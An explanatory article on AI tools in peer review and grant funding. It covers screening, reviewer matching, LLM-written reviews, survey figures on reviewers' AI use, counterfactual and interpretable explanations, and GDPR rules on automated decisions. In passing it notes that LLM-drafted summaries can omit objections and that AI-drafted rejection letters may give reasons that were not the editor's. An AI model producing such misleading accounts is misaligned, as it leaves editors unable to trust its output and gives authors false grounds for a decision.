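# Explaining AI-influenced editorial and funding decisions: what reviewers and authors must be told

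## Which editorial and funding decisions do automated recommendations influence?

In peer review, journals, academic conferences and research funders ask specialists to judge a piece of work before publishing or funding it. An editor, or a programme officer or panel at a funder, weighs the specialists' reports and decides. Porsdam Mann, Aboy and colleagues point out in *AI and the Future of Academic Peer Review* that publication decisions affect hiring, promotion and later grants.

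Peer review is short of reviewers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues note that at five Elsevier journals, reviewers accepted 30.9% of invitations in 2017, down from 43.6% in 2010. Submissions have also grown. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the year before, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*. Editors and organisers have turned to software, much of which produces automated recommendations, meaning scores, flags, rankings or written assessments of a submission that a person may act on.

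### From submission to decision

Software usually checks a manuscript before an editor opens it. Simple checks catch papers that are too long or that name their authors when the journal requires anonymity. Plagiarism checkers such as Turnitin and Crossref's Similarity Check compare the text with millions of published articles. Statcheck recalculates results from the numbers in the paper to find errors in the reported statistics. Some journals also run detectors that estimate how much of a text a chatbot wrote, though Mohammad Hosseini, an AI ethics researcher and journal editor, said in Undark's *Will AI Help or Hinder Scientific Publishing?* that these tools are still quite limited.

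Next, the editor decides whether to send the paper for full review. Editors reject many papers at this stage, which is called desk rejection. A screening model can sort submissions by predicting which ones reviewers would score low. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thelwall and Yaghi as an early demonstration.

The remaining papers then need reviewers. The Toronto Paper Matching System, which several machine-learning conferences adopted, compares the topics of a submission with those of each candidate's publications. The choice of reviewer can determine the outcome, because a specialist in a rival method may read the same paper very differently from a sympathetic one.

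AI enters the reviews themselves when a reviewer privately consults a chatbot or when organisers openly commission a machine review. AAAI did the latter, adding one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. Software can also check human-written reviews. At the International Conference on Learning Representations, organisers offered AI-generated feedback to the writers of randomly chosen reviews. Porsdam Mann and colleagues report that the reviews revised in response were longer and that blinded raters judged them better.

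At the end of the process, a language model can summarize several reports for the editor or draft the letter to the author. Both tasks involve choosing what to include, so the person making the decision may never see an objection that the summary omits, and a fluent letter may give reasons that weren't the editor's.

Grant proposals go through much the same steps as manuscripts, starting with an eligibility check and usually ending with a panel review. The main difference is that panels rank proposals against one another for a limited budget, so a recommendation that raises one applicant's ranking can push another below the funding cutoff. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) studied funders' use of AI from 2023 to 2025, and its *GRAIL* project published three case studies of funders that use software to match applications with reviewers. Some funders go further. For example, the "la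 Caixa" Foundation in Spain has used AI to screen proposals.

### Four kinds of tool

How far anyone can explain a recommendation depends first on what produced it.

**Fixed rules** are the easy case. The GRIM test, which checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible, is a good example. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.48. Twenty times 3.48 is 69.6, but whole-number answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of answers gives 3.48. The calculation is the complete reason for the flag, and an author can redo it on paper. (The flag may still be harmless: a typing error or an unreported missing answer would trigger it too.)

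**Trained classifiers** learn from past submissions and their outcomes. A training procedure adjusts numerical weights until the model's predictions fit those outcomes. If the model is a weighted sum of twenty features, such as the number of references or the length of the methods section, an editor can see how much each feature added to the score. If it is a neural network with millions of weights, the editor learns nothing useful about the paper by inspecting them. Even in the weighted sum, a feature's contribution reflects only a statistical association. For example, a short reference list may go with low scores in the training data without being a fault.

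**Similarity matching** turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. Some systems' matches are easier to interpret than others. A plagiarism checker can show the overlapping passages side by side, and a topic-based system can list the topics a paper and a reviewer share. Newer systems often take their numbers from a neural network, and a person can't say what any single number means.

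**Large language models**, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that developers train on very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and then adjust using human judgements of their answers. Given a manuscript and instructions, such a model writes a review that includes reasons for its verdict. The model generates those reasons in the same way as the rest of the text, so their presence does not establish that they produced the verdict. The output can also vary between runs, so Verma's team collected three reviews of every manuscript at each setting they tested.

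| Decision point | What the software produces | Usual kind of tool | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and integrity checks | Flag or overlap report | Fixed rules, similarity matching, classifier | Editorial staff, editor |
| Screening | Predicted score or ranking | Classifier or language model | Editor, programme officer |
| Reviewer matching | Ranked list of names | Similarity matching | Editor, programme officer |
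| Review | Written assessment, sometimes with a score | Language model | Reviewer, editor, panel |
| Check on a human review | Suggested changes or a flag | Language model or classifier | Reviewer, editor |
| Summary | Condensed account of the reviews | Language model | Editor, panel |
| Feedback | Draft letter | Language model | Editor, programme officer |

### What there is to explain, and to whom

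In a hypothetical case, a screening model predicts that reviewers would give a manuscript 3.1 out of 10. The editor sees the score, looks through the paper and rejects it without review. When the author asks for an explanation, she might get any of three different answers.

The journal could explain the system by saying that it trained the model on ten years of its own reviews, that the model processes only the title, abstract and reference list, and that in tests one in eight of the papers scoring below 4 would have been accepted. It could explain the output by saying what in this manuscript lowered its score to 3.1. Or it could explain the editor's decision, perhaps that she thought the sample was too small to support the main claim.

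An author can receive one of these explanations without the others. A journal can describe its system accurately and in detail without telling an author why her paper was rejected. An editor can give sound scientific objections in a rejection letter without mentioning that he looked for them only because the score was low. And even a good explanation of the output doesn't explain the decision if the editor ignored the score.

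The people who want explanations also differ in what they need to know. Reviewers, editors and programme officers use the recommendation. They have the submission in front of them and can override the software, and they need to know whether to believe the recommendation in this case. Authors and applicants are subject to the decision. They typically see a letter and perhaps the reviews, cannot override anything, and need to know whether the decision rested on a mistake they could contest. The same researcher may be in each position at different times, and a reviewer can become a subject while reviewing if the journal runs an AI-text detector on her report.

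Authors often do not know there is any AI use to ask about. In a 2025 survey by the publisher Frontiers, 75% of researchers could not tell whether journals themselves use AI, according to NextShark's *Half of peer reviewers now use AI*.

### How common is AI use in reviewing?

The most widely repeated figure, that 53% of reviewers use AI tools, comes from that Frontiers survey of 1,645 active researchers in May and June 2025, and appears on Frontiers' *Science news* page. Most of these reviewers use AI to draft reports, tidy their prose or summarise the manuscript, and only about 19% use it to assess methods, statistics or experimental design, as News Ghana reported from the same whitepaper. Use was highest among early-career researchers (87%) and in China (77%).

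IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, found a lower figure among physical scientists in the same year. In UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?*, it reported that 32% had used generative AI in some form when reviewing, most often to improve a review's flow and grammar. IOP does not permit reviewers to write any part of a report with generative AI, so some respondents may have had reason not to disclose their use. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025 discussion* (2025), the publisher compares its result with the 12% in a 2024 Wiley survey and suggests that either the field or the later date could explain the higher figure.

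Surveys of AI use depend on how candid respondents are and what they count as use. Editors at the management journal *Organization Science* instead ran Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 10,389 reviews the journal handled between January 2021 and February 2026 (Cohen, *AI is flooding peer review*). The newsletter Scalene reports that nearly 40% of the journal's reviews now contain some AI-generated text, and that the fastest-growing group is reviews scoring between 30% and 70%.

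Even when it makes no errors, a detector can miss AI's influence on a reviewer's judgment because it examines only the wording. A reviewer who asks a chatbot what is wrong with a paper and then writes up the answer in her own words should score near zero, while one who does all the thinking and has a chatbot fix her English may score high. The first reviewer's use of AI matters far more to anyone trying to explain a decision. The figures therefore suggest that roughly a third to a half of reviewers in the groups surveyed had used AI by mid-2025, but they don't measure how often AI changed what a reviewer recommended.

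### How good are AI-written reviews?

Human reviewers set a lower bar for automated tools than one might expect. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a mean agreement between reviewers of about 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also cite an experiment in which reviewers found, on average, two of the eight weaknesses that researchers had planted in a manuscript.

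King and Worthington (October 2026) make the strongest claim for AI in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They took 124 papers and 134 human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. These reviews are unusually good. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a purpose-built prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs blind. King and Worthington report that the AI reviews were better on every criterion, contained no fabricated sources, and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human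 rate.

An AI judge may favor a review just because it is written in AI prose. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and the human editors are a further check. A bigger limitation here is that rapidPeer's reviewers are instructed to help the author revise, and not to concentrate on whether the paper suits a particular journal. The result therefore concerns how useful the comments are, and provides little evidence on whether an editor should trust an AI's advice to reject. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the comments led to better papers.

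King and Worthington cite a comparison by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok that instead favours human reviewers. King and Worthington report that human reviews of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and more varied substantive points than ChatGPT's. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal* that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context. Their study compared ChatGPT with a journal's ordinary reviewers, so both the AI system and the type of reviewer differed from those in King and Worthington's comparison.

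Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, did look at verdicts. They took 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, 20 accepted and 20 rejected, with the 77 human reviews from the first round, and generated 41 reviews with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Two investigators rewrote all 118 reviews into one template to hide their origin, and two editors scored them blind on seven qualities. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. (The text counts five qualities on which AI did significantly better; the paper's own table of results shows six.)

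The AI's recommendation matched the journal's final decision for 27 of 40 papers (67.5%). The majority recommendation of the human reviewers matched it at a similar rate, for 23 of the 32 papers without a tied vote (71.9%). Zancanaro and colleagues call this non-inferiority, but they don't state how much worse the AI could be and still qualify, and the sample is too small to support the claim. A rough calculation, treating the two rates as independent, is consistent with the AI being anywhere from about 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better. The comparison also favours the humans, since the editor presumably had their reviews when deciding and never saw the AI's. The journal's decision is also an imperfect measure of a paper's merit, since all 20 rejected manuscripts were eventually published.

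Other studies suggest that language models are least dependable when giving a verdict. In *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers*, which covers 300 manuscripts sent to ophthalmology-related journals, human reviewers advised rejecting 73%, and ChatGPT and Gemini 2% each. Verma's team gave 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference to six OpenAI models. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Verma compares these rates with the conference's actual acceptance rate of under 25%, which is fair only if the 137 papers are typical of its submissions. The cardiology reviews, by contrast, advised rejection 41% of the time, slightly more often than the human ones. Leniency seems to depend heavily on the model and its instructions, so any honest account of an AI recommendation includes both.

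An AI review can therefore contain better criticism than human reviews of the same paper but a worse recommendation. The developers of CMU Paper Reviewer, a Carnegie Mellon University tool, had expert scientists judge each comment in reviews of 78 papers, rather than the verdicts. On whole reviews, GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the top-rated human for 48.6% of papers, according to the tool's project page.

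All of these comparisons concern papers, so a funder cannot learn from them how AI assessment of grant proposals would work in a real competition, where a panel ranks applicants against one another.

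## What makes an explanation of such a decision sufficient?

An explanation can be sufficient only for a particular purpose, because editors and authors need different things from it. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of explainability. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles on user studies and found that writers used "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" almost interchangeably. Users' questions are easier to specify. They ask why the system gave this result, why it didn't give another, what would happen if the input changed, and how to get a different result.

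### What is the explanation for?

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) say that explaining an automated decision, such as a refused loan, can aim to help the person affected understand it, contest it, or get a better result next time. Editors have a fourth aim, to check the recommendation before acting on it. The ethicist Ibo van de Poel makes a similar division in *Using AI for decision support*, his slides for the Committee on Publication Ethics. He thinks that editors need to understand a tool's limitations and biases, that authors have a right to know the reasons for a rejection, and that those reasons should be good.

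To check the 3.1 out of 10 that a screening model gave the manuscript in the earlier example, the editor needs to know what the score leaves out. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a similar problem in American courts, where COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. An editor whose screening model processes only the title, abstract and references could easily assume that the score covers the methods, and so not check them.

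To contest the decision, the author needs an explanation specific enough to be proved wrong. It should include the facts used to produce the score, since the software may have miscounted her references or misread a table. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and Rudin calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73% if the errors are independent). A general description of the model would not reveal these errors. If the appeal still considers the original score, the author also needs to know what in it she can challenge. If a person decides afresh and ignores the software, Wachter and colleagues point out that an explanation of the original output has little practical effect on the new decision.

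To improve a resubmission, an author needs to know what she can change that would improve her chances in the next decision. "Outside the journal's scope" is a good explanation for this purpose, because she can then submit to another journal. But it doesn't help an editor check whether the software classifies scope correctly.

### Cause and justification

A cause is what actually moved the model or the editor. A justification is an argument that the decision was right under the criteria the journal or funder has published. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how philosophers and psychologists understand explanation, notes that a justification need not describe the actual decision process at all. Consider this invented notice:

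> Our screening model ranked your manuscript in the bottom tenth of this month's submissions, chiefly because of its short reference list. The study's 24 participants are too few to support its main claim.

Suppose both sentences are true. The sentence about the reference list gives a cause of the rejection but doesn't help justify it, because no journal lists "enough references" among its reasons for judging a study sound. The sentence about the participants is based on a standard that journals do publish, and it may be all the justification the decision needs. But if the editor looked for faults only because of the low ranking, the small sample justifies the rejection without having caused it. Either sentence alone would still read like an explanation to the author.

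A sufficient explanation gives the cause of a decision as well as its justification, because the cause shows whether the journal applied its criteria evenly. A paper with too few participants, say 20, deserves rejection however the editor noticed the problem. But if another manuscript with 20 participants got a high score and went out for review, the two decisions together are unfair, even though each may look defensible alone. Neither author could discover this from a letter about sample sizes.

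A cause alone is also insufficient. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. One can accurately describe how the belief depends on the birthday, but the belief is still silly. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to let people assess whether an automated decision is justified. Van de Poel thinks the available methods often fail to do this because they provide causal explanations, while editorial decisions call for reasons. Both observations seem right, and they imply that an author who wants to contest a decision needs both the cause and the justification, each labelled as such.

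### Rejected rather than what?

An explanation can cite a true cause and still not answer the question someone asked. Miller draws on more than 250 publications, and his best-known conclusion is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why P happened rather than Q, where P is the fact and Q, the "foil", is what they had expected. In Miller's example, software labels a picture as a spider. Someone who asks why it isn't a beetle needs to hear only that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six, so the explanation can leave out the eyes and wings.

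The foil is often unstated, and a rejected author could have several in mind. If she wonders why the editor didn't send the paper for review, a low predicted score is relevant. If she wonders why she wasn't invited to revise, she needs to know why the editor thought the fault couldn't be fixed. If she is thinking of a similar paper that the journal published last month, the answer has to mention a difference between the two. Grant applicants are nearly always in this last position because they compete for one budget. An application that fell just below the funding line may have nothing wrong with it, and truthfully explaining why it wasn't funded may involve the merits of a confidential rival. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a foil, as Miller acknowledges, but they associate the exceptions with curiosity, whereas people who have just been turned down usually have an alternative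 in mind.

Miller also finds that explanations are selective. A complete list of causes would run back indefinitely, so people pick one or two. *Selective Explanations* (2023) starts from this finding and treats selectivity as the property that current explanation techniques lack. On this view, someone still has to choose, from everything that contributed to a score, what matters to the person asking. Miller adds that statistics alone tend to disappoint, since an author told that "papers like yours usually score poorly" would still want to know why.

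The journal chooses which reasons to give an author, and this creates a risk. Miller observes that the explainer and the recipient may want different things, and that if the explainer's aim is to win trust, a convincing explanation might work better than the most likely one. An author preparing an appeal needs the most likely explanation, even if it is less convincing. Miller's survey describes which explanations people seek and find natural, so it is good evidence that explanations should be short and address the right comparison. It is weaker evidence about what makes an explanation sufficient, since an author may find an explanation natural and still be misled by it.

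### The nearest paper that would have passed

Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations, which are contrastive by design. Such an explanation states that the system gave one result because certain inputs had certain values, and that it would have given another had those values been different and everything else the same. It need not describe how the model works internally. In their standard example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it had the income been £45,000.

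Call the model f, the actual input x, and the desired output y′. The task is to find a new input x′ that gives the desired output and lies as close to x as possible. Wachter and colleagues search for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalises any x′ whose output misses the target, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The search repeats with a larger λ each time until the output is close enough to the target.

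The explanation an author receives then depends on d, the measure of how far a changed paper is from the original. Suppose a journal scores papers as 0.5 × methods + 0.3 × novelty + 0.2 × clarity, with a pass mark of 6. A paper with 6 for methods, 5 for novelty and 5 for clarity gets 3 + 1.5 + 1 = 5.5 and fails. Raising methods to 7 or clarity to 7.5 would add half a point, enough to pass. The journal could therefore truthfully tell the author that the paper would have passed with a 7 for methods, or that it would have passed with a 7.5 for clarity. The first explanation suggests more laboratory work, while the second suggests copy-editing.

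Which change counts as nearest depends on how the journal measures distance. If it adds up the changes in marks, methods is nearest, at 1 point against 2.5 for clarity. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, so that a change counts for less where differences are common. Suppose this deviation is 0.5 for methods and novelty and 1.5 for clarity. The change in methods then counts as 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 and the change in clarity as 2.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.67, so clarity is nearest. Squaring the changes gives a third answer, because it favours many small changes over one large one.

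| Measure of distance | Nearest passing marks (methods, novelty, clarity) | Advice it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes | 7, 5, 5 | Strengthen the methods |
| Sum of the changes, each divided by typical variation | 6, 5, 7.5 | Rewrite for clarity |
| Sum of the squared changes | About 6.7, 5.4, 5.3 | Improve everything slightly |

The same thing happens with real data. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They then looked for the smallest changes to each student's data that would have produced an average prediction. When they measured those changes by plain squared distance, one answer included an earlier grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. When they divided the distance for each variable by its typical variation, the answer left the earlier grades alone and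 changed the exam score instead. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals where one would mislead. The invented author would be better off with both sentences.

Counterfactual explanations are good at exposing some kinds of unfairness. For the Black students in the law-school data, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race, which showed that the prediction depended on it. If a journal's counterfactuals changed an author's country, the journal would have similar evidence against its model. But a counterfactual that leaves the country unchanged does not show that country was irrelevant, because it describes only some of what the output depends on.

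Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice. The counterfactual raises the methods mark and holds clarity fixed, but an author can't change one mark directly. If she runs another experiment, the paper may become harder to follow and get a lower mark for clarity. The editor may also have changed the model or the pass mark by the time she resubmits. And if she passes by polishing the prose, the methods are still weak. Van de Poel warns that authors will game a system once they understand it. Rudin replies to this general worry that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, because raising a good measure of quality should mean raising quality. Her reply works for the methods mark in the example but less well for clarity, which a chatbot can improve in minutes without changing the science.

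The method also assumes that the model's inputs mean something to a person. If the model processes raw text, the nearest manuscript that would pass may differ from the original only by three odd word swaps. Computer scientists call such inputs adversarial examples, and *Semantics and explanation* (2020) raises this objection to counterfactual explanations of deep neural networks in general. Wachter and colleagues themselves caution that x′ must come from a possible world as well as a near one, and that nobody yet knew how to ensure this reliably for complex data such as photographs.

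### Should journals use only models that people can read?

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid these difficulties by using models simple enough for people to follow directly. She argues that if a second model built to explain an opaque one matched it perfectly, the journal could discard the original and use the second model instead. If it matched, say, 90% of the time, it would misdescribe one case in ten, and the reader couldn't tell which. She considers it a myth that simple models must be less accurate.

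Rudin's main example is a one-sentence alternative to COMPAS. The rule predicts another arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and otherwise predicts none. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. She also reports that in a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, and the larger gains came from people understanding the results and correcting the data. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this proposal with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the model. Rudin also suggests a milder requirement that organisations introducing an opaque model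 report how accurate a readable alternative would be.

Rudin's case for readable models is hard to dispute when a screening model uses countable features, because an author can recompute 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 herself. But if a language model assigns the 6 and the 5s, the formula is readable while the step that produces its inputs is still opaque. Rudin's claim that readable models need not be less accurate is also strongest for structured data with meaningful features, which a manuscript is not. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, share her low opinion of after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold", but maintain that readable models are sometimes less accurate and that policymakers should face the trade-off openly. The published evidence on AI reviewing doesn't settle which of them is right about manuscripts, because the strongest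 AI reviews come from large language models and nobody has a readable system that writes comparable ones.

People also can't tell whether a model's rules are good just by reading them. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish models that people can't understand from models they can understand but whose rules make no intuitive sense. A model that penalizes short reference lists could be the second kind. People normally judge a rule by whether it seems reasonable, but that fails when machine learning is used because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed. Selbst and Barocas therefore examine how the model was developed, including the options its developers rejected and the constraints they worked under. At the invented journal, that means asking who chose 0.5 for methods, why the pass mark is 6, and whether anyone tried leaving clarity out.

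This kind of documentation suits an editorial board or scholarly society deciding whether the system should exist, but it won't tell an author why her paper got 5.5. It is also better evidence that a team was careful than that its choices were correct, since a careful team can choose bad weights. Still, it is the only one of these proposals that addresses whether the rules themselves are justified, and a journal could write it once for all its authors.

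### Would a good track record be enough?

A journal might argue that explanations don't matter if the tool is right. People take medicines whose mechanism they don't understand because trials show that they work, and the journal could say that a screening model with validated accuracy deserves the same trust.

The comparison fails for criteria that have no right answer to check against. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewer guidelines and asked whether anyone could establish the correct answer at the time of the decision. They rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. For five others, including technical soundness and reproducibility, the available evidence is limited. They think novelty, significance, fit with the venue and clarity have no reliable answer. Novelty and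 clarity make up half of the total weight in the worked example.

If developers test a model against past reviewers' scores or past decisions, success means agreeing with people who agree with one another only slightly better than chance. It could also mean reproducing their prejudices. According to Van de Poel, a model might pick up bias from old editorial decisions against non-native speakers, certain countries and work outside the prevailing paradigm. Rudin cites a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine. A model that relies on such a shortcut can pass validation and then fail as soon as the equipment changes.

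A model's accuracy is an average over many papers. If one in eight low-scoring papers would have been accepted, an editor can use that figure to decide how far to trust the model. But an author who hears only that figure can't tell whether her paper is one of those exceptions, and has nothing to say in an appeal. A track record is therefore good evidence for checking a tool, particularly on tasks with a verifiable answer such as recalculating statistics or spotting missing disclosures, but it doesn't explain the decision on a particular paper.

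### Or should AI have no say at all?

Akhil Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, argues in Times Higher Education that AI may help with the paperwork of reviewing, but only a peer can decide that a paper belongs in the scientific conversation. Human reviewers can be questioned and persuaded, and they have a stake in whether a finding is true. On this view, no explanation of an AI verdict could be sufficient, however detailed, because no person is answerable for the verdict.

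Bhardwaj's worry about responsibility is well founded. Van de Poel agrees that software can't be accountable and that crucial decisions must trace back to at least one person. This is a reason to make an editor answer for the decision, but she can still do that after taking advice from software if she has checked the advice and can defend the reasons as her own. Bhardwaj also claims that AI reviews only mimic the surface of a referee's report, which fits poorly with the recent comparison in which AI reviews contained fewer incorrect claims than human ones. He concedes that assistance is hard to distinguish from authorship, which makes a ban difficult to enforce.

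Wang and colleagues propose that no one, human or machine, should both write a criticism and convert it into a score or recommendation, and that someone else should check each judgement before it counts towards the decision. They propose asking whether evidence supports the criticism, whether the criticism interprets the submission correctly, and whether the fault is serious enough for the weight placed on it. In one version, humans write the criticism and an AI system assigns the rating, which is nearly the opposite of what Bhardwaj wants. They have tried the scheme on only one borderline submission, with four human supervisors, one area chair and ChatGPT-5.1, so they have tested only whether it is feasible. The three questions are useful even without the scheme. In the invented notice, the criticism of the small sample passes if 24 participants are too few for the claim. The criticism of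 the short reference list fails the third question, because even if the list is short, that may not justify rejection.

### Human reviewers are opaque too

One objection to all these demands is that we don't make them of human reviewers, who are often anonymous, may not know what swayed them, and are not asked how their minds work. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They review evidence that human decision-making also has serious transparency problems, and conclude that AI fares little worse in some respects and better in others. Young (2022) describes similar work by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, indicating that people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand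 how humans decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent because it is already at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Even if the comparison is right, it is doubtful that the conclusion follows, since finding that reviewers are as opaque as software could just as well be a reason to ask more of reviewers. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further and defends a double standard, arguing that algorithms should meet the higher standard in two kinds of situation.

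In peer review, two differences support asking for more evidence about a model's judgments than about a reviewer's. A screening model with an irrational bias against short reference lists applies it to every submission, while a reviewer with the same bias harms only the papers she receives. Evidence about a model is also easier to get, so it is reasonable to ask for more of it. A journal can rerun the model on an altered manuscript to see what changes, but it can't do this with a reviewer who has already read the paper and formed a view.

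Those differences concern causes and don't support a higher standard of justification for machines, so Zerilli and colleagues have a point. If "too few participants" is an adequate reason from a human reviewer, it is also adequate from a language model, provided the editor has checked that it's true. The same standard applies to inadequate reasons. If a machine's "not sufficiently novel" is inadequate without further explanation, then human reviewers have been giving authors inadequate explanations for a long time.

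## What do the law and the rules of journals and funders require?

In most countries a private journal may reject a paper without giving a reason. Few laws mention peer review, so an author who wants to know how software influenced a rejection has to rely on more general laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle information about people, and the EU's AI Act regulates certain uses of AI. France and Canada have rules on algorithms in public administration, and the United States requires federal agencies to justify their decisions. Journals and funders also have their own policies, which bind people only through membership, contract or the conditions of submitting and reviewing.

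Which rules apply depends largely on who made the decision.

| Rule | Force | Private journal | Public funder | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Binding | Yes, if under EU law | Yes, if under EU law | Yes, if under EU law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Binding | Only for listed high-risk uses | Only for listed high-risk uses | Only for listed high-risk uses |
| French code, Article R.311-3-1-2 | Binding | No | French public bodies | Generally no |
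| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Binding within the federal government | No | Federal bodies | No |
| US Administrative Procedure Act | Binding | No | Federal agencies | No |
| Guidance from editors' associations | Voluntary | If it signs up | No | No |
| A publisher's or funder's own policy | Condition of taking part | Its own | Its own | Its own |

### Is a manuscript score personal data?

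The GDPR applies equally to commercial publishers, research councils and charitable foundations that operate from the EU, and to some outside it, when they process personal data (information that relates to an identifiable person).

In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy exam in Ireland, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them were his personal data. A named author's manuscript and its score seem much the same, though one could doubt that the score relates to the author, since a manuscript is usually about something else, such as proteins or medieval trade. A review is also meant to test the work, whereas an exam is meant to test the candidate.

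If the score is personal data, Article 15 lets the author obtain it. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decision-making. The organisation definitely owes this information for decisions that fall under Article 22, but may not owe it for others. Article 22 covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

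An author's right to have the logic explained therefore turns on whether the software made a "decision" and whether that decision was "solely" automated.

### When a score is already a decision

Both words were at issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a Court of Justice of the European Union case usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for an explanation, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and pointed out that its clients made the lending decisions.

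The Court held that SCHUFA had made a decision merely by calculating the score, because "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation about a person's ability to pay. The calculation was automated, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the German court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Article 22 therefore applies to the score itself when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter a contract.

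The Court was mainly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its scores to the applicant. The bank would have to explain it but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates them.

A publisher that buys scores from a software company could easily be in the bank's position, with an editor who sees 3.1 out of 10 without knowing how the company calculated it. The one legal difference is that SCHUFA decided for itself why and how to process people's data, which made it a "controller" under the GDPR. A company that runs a model on a journal's instructions is normally a "processor", and the journal remains responsible for answering the author. In practice, the journal has to secure the information it needs through its contract with the vendor before anyone asks.

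### Does a human sign-off take screening outside Article 22?

Suppose the screening model at the invented journal gives 200 manuscripts a score below 4. If the editor rejects all 200 without opening them, the rejections are solely automated on any sensible reading, even though she signs them. If she reads every paper and sends 80 out for review despite their scores, she is treating the score as advice, and Article 22 very probably doesn't apply.

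The difficult case is the editor who looks briefly at each of the 200 papers and rejects 196. Law360's commentary *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* suggests that the rule would apply to her. On its reading, bank staff may well have taken part in the lending decisions, but they followed the SCHUFA score almost every time, and the Court considered that enough for the rule to apply.

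The judgment is narrower. The Court of Justice of the European Union found that the way SCHUFA produced the score met the "solely automated" condition, and considered the banks' behaviour only when it asked how seriously the score affected the applicant. It also stressed that the case involved three parties. A journal that runs its own model has no outside agency and can find out how the model works, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. The journal could argue that the editor makes the only decision, so a human is involved. The author could reply that a score which settles the outcome has the same effect whoever calculated it. The author seems to have the better argument, since her rights would otherwise depend on whether the journal had outsourced the scoring, but the judgment doesn't settle the point.

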